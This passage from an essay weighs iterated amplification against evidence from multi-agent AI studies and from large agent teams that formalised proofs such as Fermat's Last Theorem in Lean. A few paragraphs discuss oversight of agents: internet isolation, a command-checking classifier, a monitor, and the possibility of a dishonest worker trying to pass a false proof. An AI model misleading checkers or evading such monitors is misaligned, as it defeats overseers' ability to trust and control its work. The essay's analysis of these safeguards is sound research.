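Averaged over all the tasks and types of team, teams did 0.3% worse than a single agent, but they did 81% better in finance and 39% to 70% worse in Minecraft. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to the structure of the work. In finance, one agent can study a company's official filings while another reads the news and a third looks into its operations, whereas in Minecraft every action changes what the next one should be.

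In one example, a single agent looked up the recipe for a stone wall, moved the blocks into place and made the wall, in three turns. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to make the wall. Only the third job was necessary, since looking up a recipe is instant and every agent could already see the inventory.

This failure was due more to the manager than to the task. A good manager would have given the whole job to one worker, and the team would have done about as well as a single agent. Supporters of the tools-and-budgets reading can therefore treat the failure as a fixable mistake, though the managers made it with every model family. It is not evidence for tacit skill, because anyone can write down how to make a wall.

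The success in finance is also less clear than it looks, because most of the improvement may have come from several agents doing more searching rather than from a manager dividing the work or combining the results. Workers who never communicated still did 57% better there than a single agent, which is about 70% of the best team's gain, and a program merely joined their outputs together.

Extra computation may explain some of the rest. Kim and colleagues limited the total number of rounds, so each member of a team got fewer rounds than an agent working alone. But they reported that teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent for the same performance. They also tested only 20 software problems and 20 command-line problems per combination, so small differences on those tasks mean little.

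Their statistical analysis suggests that teams stop being worthwhile once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. Office work is an exception in their data because the best team improved on a single agent that succeeded 63% of the time. If the rule roughly holds, it is awkward for iterated amplification, because each round of distillation is supposed to produce a better single model. That model would then gain less from the next round of teamwork, at least until the developers moved on to harder tasks.

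### Comparisons at equal computation

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) held constant the number of tokens that models could use for thinking. Their questions require finding several facts in sequence, such as the birthplace of a certain film director's wife. They tested five kinds of team with four models and budgets from 100 to 10,000 tokens.

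With 1,000 tokens, a single model answered 41.8% of questions correctly on average, compared with 37.9% for a team that divided the question into successive steps and 36.9% for one that divided it into parallel subtasks. With 10,000 tokens, these two teams were still behind, at 38.7% and 39.9% against the single model's 42.6%. In the three other teams, several copies of the model each worked on the whole question, and another copy combined their answers or chose among them. These teams nearly caught up with the single model at the larger budget, scoring 42.0% to 42.3%.

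Tran and Kiela explain the advantage of a single model with a result from information theory. If $C$ is everything that one model can see, $M$ is the notes that a team passes on, and $Y$ is the right answer, then

$$I(Y;C) \geq I(Y;M),$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. The notes come from $C$, so they can't contain anything about the answer that $C$ lacks. A single model could always write the same notes to itself and use only those, so it needn't do worse.

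But the argument assumes a model that makes perfect use of everything it is given. Tran and Kiela made this harder by replacing some of the words with random ones. The single model did better when they replaced 30% of the words, but the team that worked in successive steps did clearly better at 70%. This fits the OOLONG results, where GPT-5 had the whole text but couldn't use it. Division helps when the material is too long or too confusing for one model to handle at once.

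The team's mistakes resembled those of people who see only part of a problem. Tran and Kiela compared how Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 1,175 questions as a single model and as a step-by-step team. On 124 questions the single model was right and the team was wrong, and on 72 the reverse was true. When only the team was wrong, it had usually considered more people and places than the single model and drifted from the question. In 23 cases the right answer appeared somewhere in the team's reasoning but not in its final reply.

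Newer comparisons suggest that the problem is general. In *PACE* (November 2026), Sajjadi Mohammadabadi pooled nine studies covering 516 versions of teams. Many such studies compare a team with one quick answer from a single model, although the team has made many more calls. The team beat that single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these the advantage disappeared when the single model could also answer several times and take a vote. On average, teams did 4.2 percentage points worse than votes or other baselines with similar budgets.

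One of the nine studies, by Choi and colleagues (2025), shows that a team of model copies can beat a single answer even when discussion makes the team less accurate. Averaged over 14 combinations of models and tests, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, and five copies that debated were right 71.5% of the time. But a simple vote on the five copies' answers from before the debate was right 74.7% of the time.

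Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a simple account of how this happens. If a round of discussion corrects 20% of wrong answers but talks copies out of 10% of right ones, a group's accuracy moves towards

$$\frac{0.20}{0.20 + 0.10} \approx 67\%.$$

A group that starts at 50% improves, while one that starts at 75% gets worse. The debate also uses many more tokens than the vote. If questions and answers are about equally long, five copies debating for two rounds use as many tokens as 20 separate answers, so a fair comparison would be with a vote of 20.

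In all these comparisons, every copy could see the whole question. Amplification is mainly for cases where no worker sees everything, so communication can add information. In an extreme case, three workers each hold one digit, 0 or 1, and must work out whether the sum is odd. Knowing any two digits reveals nothing about the answer without the third. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave each copy of a model part of the evidence for choosing among four options, the copies did worse than random guessing. This is a poor result on the kind of work amplification needs, but it comes from one freely available model, far from the strongest of 2026, and stronger models may share evidence better.

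These results don't refute Christiano's test, in which the group only has to beat a single copy with the same short step budget. Majority voting often passes that test and is a good way to amplify a model, but it can only pick out an answer that copies already give fairly often. If voting were always the best use of extra computation, amplification would soon stall at problems that no copy gets right alone. OOLONG-Pairs is the best counterexample in these studies, because GPT-5 scored almost zero alone, so voting on its answers would have been useless.

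A team's success may not depend on having separate workers. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) reports that one agent with a library of written instructions can do about as well as a team of specialists while using far fewer tokens. The single agent becomes unreliable when the library grows past a certain size and many of its instructions are easy to confuse. A group that tried to replace an expert's experience with a long list of lessons would face the same problem.

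Most of these experiments used models that companies have since replaced with much stronger ones. This probably affects the scores more than the comparison between single models and teams. When Tran and Kiela tested successive versions of Gemini without a limit on thinking, single models and teams both improved, but the teams never did better than the single models.

### Skill that is already in the weights

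Comparing models with people also leaves out an important difference. A model's weights hold skills learned from an enormous number of examples, and the model has all of them available at every step, however short. A model called for two seconds is more like a lifelong expert working for two seconds than like Yudkowsky's worker, who began the day knowing only arithmetic.

OOLONG offers a rough measure of this. To classify a line of text, a helper has to judge what it means. Without helpers, the system had to rely more on code, and Zhang and colleagues saw Qwen3-Coder fall back on keyword rules. Removing the helpers lowered GPT-5's score from 56 to 36. The system divided the text among the helpers, but it didn't divide the judgment of what a sentence means, which nobody had put into rules.

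On BrowseComp-Plus, the main model also often relied on knowledge it already had, and never wrote down, to decide where to search. A worker without that knowledge could have followed the same procedure and not known which names to look for. The success of such a system therefore shows that work can be divided among workers who already have the necessary skills, but not that the skills themselves can be divided.

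The effect of a missing skill is easiest to see with pictures. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently over repeated tries and close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Longer reasoning helped far less with visual questions than with text and symbols. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which used 2,876 visual questions, also found consistent weaknesses on things that people see without effort.

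Longer reasoning adds explicit steps, and here those steps were a poor substitute for seeing, as the tacit-skill reading predicts. A model that hasn't registered the steam can't recover it by writing more text, just as Ought's judges couldn't recover what a quotation had left out. But the models reasoned alone, so this isn't a test of division, and giving each mug to a separate copy might have helped. Kelly and colleagues also chose questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so the 73% may not hold for easy questions in general. A group of people would have no trouble with the mugs, since anyone can count them within a short step.

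A model that already understands language, mathematics and law is a much better starting point for amplification than a stranger with ten minutes. But relying on skills stored in the model's weights weakens the case for trusting the amplified system. People can read every note that the copies exchange and still not know why a copy judged a sentence as it did. That judgement came from ordinary training rather than from a process in which people approved each step.

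The harder part of the tacit-skill argument concerns skills that no worker has at the start, and none of these experiments required one. The strategy for the Towers of Hanoi is in many textbooks, and the questions about films and companies have known answers. Researchers could test this part by training a model only on text from before some important idea, such as Shannon's 1948 theory of information, and asking copies limited to short steps to solve the problems that led to it. A single copy would try the same problems with the same total computation as the group. If the group found the idea and the single copy didn't, that would be strong evidence that divided work can produce new concepts, though a failure by the group would be weaker evidence that it can't.

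## Large teams of AI agents at work

In 2026, AI companies began giving teams of agents jobs that would take people years. The companies didn't give a single agent the same job with the same amount of computation, so we can't tell from these cases how much the teamwork helped. But the jobs were far harder than anything in the experiments, and the agents divided them into far more pieces. In the two largest cases, the agents rewrote famous mathematical proofs so that a computer could check every step.

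### Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive integers $a$, $b$ and $c$ satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof is 129 pages long and relies on many earlier results. Before a computer can check it, somebody has to write out every step in a programming language such as Lean, including the steps mathematicians skip as obvious. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard has funding until 2029 for a project that aims to do only part of this.

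In August 2026, dozens of agents running an Anthropic model did all of it in 11 days. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that they produced about six billion tokens and 13 million lines of Lean. According to Anthropic, earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after switching to Prove2Me, a platform that Tianyi Peng, the researcher who directed them, had built with colleagues at Columbia University. Relay's players had also lost track of each other's work. For the agents, better software seems to have solved the problem, as the tools-and-budgets reading predicts.

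Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prove2Me*, explain the method with a 2019 theorem about networks called hypercubes. An agent writes a short proof that assumes a few simpler statements, and Lean confirms that the theorem follows from them. Each statement becomes a separate problem. Another agent can prove it without seeing the original theorem, or divide it in the same way. Nobody can change a statement after posting it, so once agents have proved all the pieces, the theorem holds.

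This is very close to amplification's tree of questions, except that Lean confirms the pieces would be enough before anyone works on them. In Mosaic, someone who asked useless subquestions might not find out until the answers came back.

When a proof is divided into pieces, Lean can't establish in advance whether each piece is true. In the hypercube project, one agent relied on a statement that another agent disproved, and the first agent then added a missing condition. In the Fermat project, other agents usually reviewed a statement before anyone tried to prove it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes a false lemma that a reviewer failed to catch after arguing about a case instead of calculating it. Another agent did the calculation and found a counterexample before anyone had worked on a proof.

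The only mathematics people wrote for the project was the one-line statement of the theorem, though they sometimes told the agents what to work on first. The agents wrote the other statements, about 29,500 in all. They followed a published account of Wiles's proof and adapted 106 files from Buzzard's project and another one, so mathematicians had in effect already decided how to divide the proof at the upper levels.

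The size of an average piece can be estimated from the totals. If "dozens" means 50 agents working around the clock, each theorem took

$$\frac{50 \times 264 \text{ hours}}{29{,}511} \approx 27 \text{ minutes}$$

of one agent's time. With 25 agents it would be 13 minutes, close to the length of a turn in Relay. But the agents wrote about 200,000 tokens per theorem, including plans, reviews and failed attempts, which is as much text as a long novel. In text, their step budget was vastly larger than the 400 characters that Ought tried in Mosaic.

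Some pieces took much longer than the average. One agent finished a step in two hours and 16 minutes, with a 7,300-line proof, when the team had expected the step to take weeks. It finished sooner than expected mainly because a proof it had written the previous Friday already contained the hard part. A worker that exists for only one step has no earlier work of its own to reuse, though it might find the same proof in a shared library.

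The agents also repeated a lot of work because they proved each statement in isolation. About a fifth of the lines in the proof files are exact copies of material elsewhere in the project, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. If removing the copies would shorten the files by a fifth, they are 25% longer than necessary. This overhead is modest, but the estimate excludes work that agents repeated in different words.

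### A thousand agents with one lead

Martin also describes a later experiment in which 1,000 agents running a newer model proved Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. They used a third as many tokens as the earlier team, without Prove2Me or a researcher directing them. But the researchers gave them a considerable head start: the theorem and 59 intermediate statements to prove, the necessary definitions, a one-sentence sketch of the argument and 47 lemmas that the earlier team had proved. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether a thousand agents work together more efficiently than a few dozen.

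One agent led the other 999. A Russian news report, iXBT's *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026), describes how they organised themselves. Within ten minutes, the lead had set up tables in a shared database for tasks, plans, notes and finished work. It assigned each statement to a group of 16 or 17 helpers. After 27 minutes, the helpers had proved three statements and considered 47 others too hard for the time available. The lead put those 47 aside and moved nearly everyone to the remaining ten, which took about 70 minutes. When the team returned to the harder statements, the helpers increasingly created subtasks and claimed them without waiting for the lead.

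The hardest part was the Langlands–Tunnell theorem. One agent had put the chance of completing it below 1%. The lead eventually put about 750 helpers on it. They divided it into a tree of 2,418 subtasks, up to ten levels deep, and finished it 18 minutes before Lean confirmed the whole proof.

Ought's film-review trees had only two levels, and Mosaic needed a programmer to write its scheduler. Here the lead agent wrote its own scheduling system and changed the plan when the helpers reported trouble. Workers in the fixed sequences that Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein studied couldn't change the plan this way. But each helper could keep working for the whole 28.7 hours, rather than only briefly, and wrote about two million tokens on average.

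### The classification of finite simple groups

Finite simple groups are the building blocks of finite symmetry. The proof that mathematicians have found all of them runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. In October 2026, engineers and mathematicians at the company Axiom Math directed dozens of agents that rewrote it in Lean in 24 days. The Lean version has about 43.1 million lines, according to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026).

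People did more of the dividing in this project than in the Fermat one. According to Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), they split the proof into 108 milestones and about 380 tasks, or roughly 40 pages of the original per task. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues published the plan the agents received at the start in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. Lead agents then divided the harder arguments further. When an agent needed a result that had not yet been proved in Lean, it passed the proof to another agent, and all the finished work went into a shared repository. The agents wrote code faster than Lean could check it until the engineers built a new system for storing and reusing Lean's results.

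The work exposed 34 significant problems in the published record. The most serious was in a 1986 proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which the classification depends on. The agents found a counterexample to a step in that proof. Axiom consulted Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, who had worked on the original classification. The human mathematicians thought of a new route based on ideas Solomon had put forward in 1976, and the agents then proved the new theorem it required.

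We would expect this division of labour if the tacit-skill reading is right. Patiently checking small steps was enough to find the hole, but the idea for repairing it came from people who had spent much of their careers on the subject. This is only one case, though, and the agents might have found a repair themselves if Axiom had left them to work on it.

Axiom's staff have also talked about tacit skill in a later project, a translation into Lean of the Stacks Project, a 7,654-page reference work on algebraic geometry. The agents found many of their own tasks, but Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that Axiom at first relied on one of its Lean experts to teach them a human sense of taste. Axiom's chief executive, Carina Hong, said the agents later picked up taste on their own. If she is right, agents can acquire a skill of this kind, but the project doesn't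 show that a group of workers could make up for lacking it.

### One agent working for hours

Developers can also let one agent work on a task for hours instead of dividing it into short steps. A simple model gives an idea of how reliable the agent has to be. Suppose that a three-hour task consists of 18 ten-minute steps and that the agent has to get all of them right. To finish a quarter of such tasks, it needs a success rate per step of

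$$0.25^{1/18} \approx 92.6\%,$$

and to finish half of them, it needs 96.2%. Roughly halving the failures per step is therefore enough to double the number of finished tasks. Real agents notice and correct some of their mistakes, so this isn't an accurate picture of how they work. But it shows why small improvements in a model can make much longer undivided work practical.

OpenAI's mathematical results from October 2026 suggest that long stretches of work can also produce new ideas. An unreleased model solved or made progress on 372 of about 4,000 problems, many of which experts had failed to solve for decades. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* reports that the model mostly worked from a single prompt and used about three hours' worth of computation per solution on average. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* adds that 127 of the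 solutions came with code that a computer can check. One prompt can start several agents, so these results may not all come from undivided work. But they weaken the practical case for short steps, because developers who only want results may have little reason to divide a task that an agent can finish in three hours. Developers who want to inspect the reasoning would still have a reason to divide it, since three hours of a model's work is a lot to read.

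### How the teams differ from amplification

Like amplification, the proof teams use many copies of a model to split a problem, solve the pieces and combine the results, but they differ from it in several ways that matter for the dispute.

| | Amplification | The proof teams |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a step | Usually minutes of a person's time | Perhaps half an hour per theorem in the August run, with agents that kept working afterwards |
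| Access to the whole task | A worker may see only one question and the answers to its subquestions | Agents could look up plans, notes and earlier proofs |
| Automatic checker | None for tasks such as designing a transit system | Lean checked every proof |
| Trust in the workers | The result depends on their good intentions | A dishonest worker couldn't get a false proof past Lean |
| Whether a person can follow each step | A main reason for keeping steps short | Possible for a single step, hopeless for the whole proof |

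The automatic checker probably makes the biggest difference. Suppose that each of the 29,511 theorems in the August run had a 99.9% chance of being right and nobody checked them. The chance that all of them were right would be

$$0.999^{29{,}511} \approx 1.5 \times 10^{-13},$$

or less than one in a trillion. With Lean, an agent whose proof is wrong finds out and tries again. Even if half of all attempts failed, a theorem would need only two attempts on average, however deep the tree. Ought's film-review judges had no such check.

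Software offers a weaker check, because people can run a program and see whether it works. Ars Technica's *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* (2026) describes 16 agents that spent two weeks writing a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a computer. The project took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost about $20,000. It resembles Relay in that the agents built on shared code over many separate sessions. But if the agents worked around the clock, their sessions averaged about 2.7 hours, about 16 times as long as a Relay turn.

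Lean also removes most of the need to trust the workers, because it checks the proof itself, even when an agent tries to mislead. To protect against agents doing damage while they worked, Anthropic cut the agents in the thousand-agent experiment off from the internet, had a classifier check each command and file edit before it ran, and had a monitor review their actions afterwards. Amplification has to rely on the workers, and on people's ability to inspect what they do, for both kinds of protection.

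That ability is of little use at this scale. At ten seconds a line, one person would need about 18 years of full-time work to read 13 million lines. Anthropic's own model described the Fermat proof as "not readable as mathematics" when asked to assess it. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes the same problem with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, whose 17 million lines of Lean are far too many for any person to check.

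People still have to check that each formal statement means what was intended, because Lean can confirm only that a proof establishes the statement. Chen and colleagues cite an audit in which only about 43% of proved statements were faithful to the original mathematics. On Prove2Me, people therefore check the main theorem, its definitions and a list of milestones. An agent that hasn't seen the original text translates each formal statement back into ordinary mathematics, and a person compares the two versions. This isolation helps because an agent that knew the intended meaning might read it into a faulty statement. A few people can check a very large proof this way, but only because Lean checks everything else.

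### Whether the teams vindicate amplification

Supporters of amplification have good reasons to welcome these projects. Agents coordinated on tens of thousands of small, interdependent pieces of a task, though critics had doubted that large groups could coordinate on work divided this way. Agents also chose most of the lower-level divisions themselves. The early attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem failed, but the project recovered because of a better way of sharing work.

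The cost has also become manageable in some cases. Chen and colleagues report that six agents translated a textbook into 151,000 lines of Lean in 13 days, using subscriptions that cost about $400. An earlier project had used 30,000 agents and about $100,000 of computation to produce 130,000 lines from a different textbook. The newer project had both stronger models and better software, and Chen and colleagues say they can't separate the two effects with their data.

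People who hold the tacit-skill reading can accept all of this, because the agents already had the relevant skill. In the August run, one agent tried to remember why the prime 5 needs special care in Wiles's argument, and worked out the reason from results it had learned in training. Yudkowsky's one-day workers would have had no such knowledge to draw on. The mathematicians who invented the argument had also already done the part of the work that seems hardest to divide. In The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Buzzard says that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, though we do learn how far the translation of proofs into Lean has come.

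People who call amplification plausible may mean any of four claims. The projects most strongly support the claim that a workable division exists, since they produced one for each of two enormous proofs. They partly support the claim that somebody can find the division, because agents found the lower levels but had published proofs to guide them at the top. These companies could evidently afford the extra work, though nobody has compared it with the work a single agent would need. The projects give almost no support to the claim that divided work stays trustworthy without an automatic checker.

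A few changes could make the thousand-agent experiment a much closer test of amplification. Each helper would start afresh on every piece, see only its own statement and the results it needs, and write only up to a fixed limit. The researchers would give the team the theorem without the 59 intermediate statements, and give a single agent the same total computation for comparison. Lean would still check the proofs, so the test would provide no evidence about trust. But if the helpers did nearly as well as the first team, it would be hard to argue that the first team succeeded only because its agents could remember their work and see the whole project. To test whether division can replace missing skill, the researchers would also need a model that hadn't learned Wiles's argument in training.
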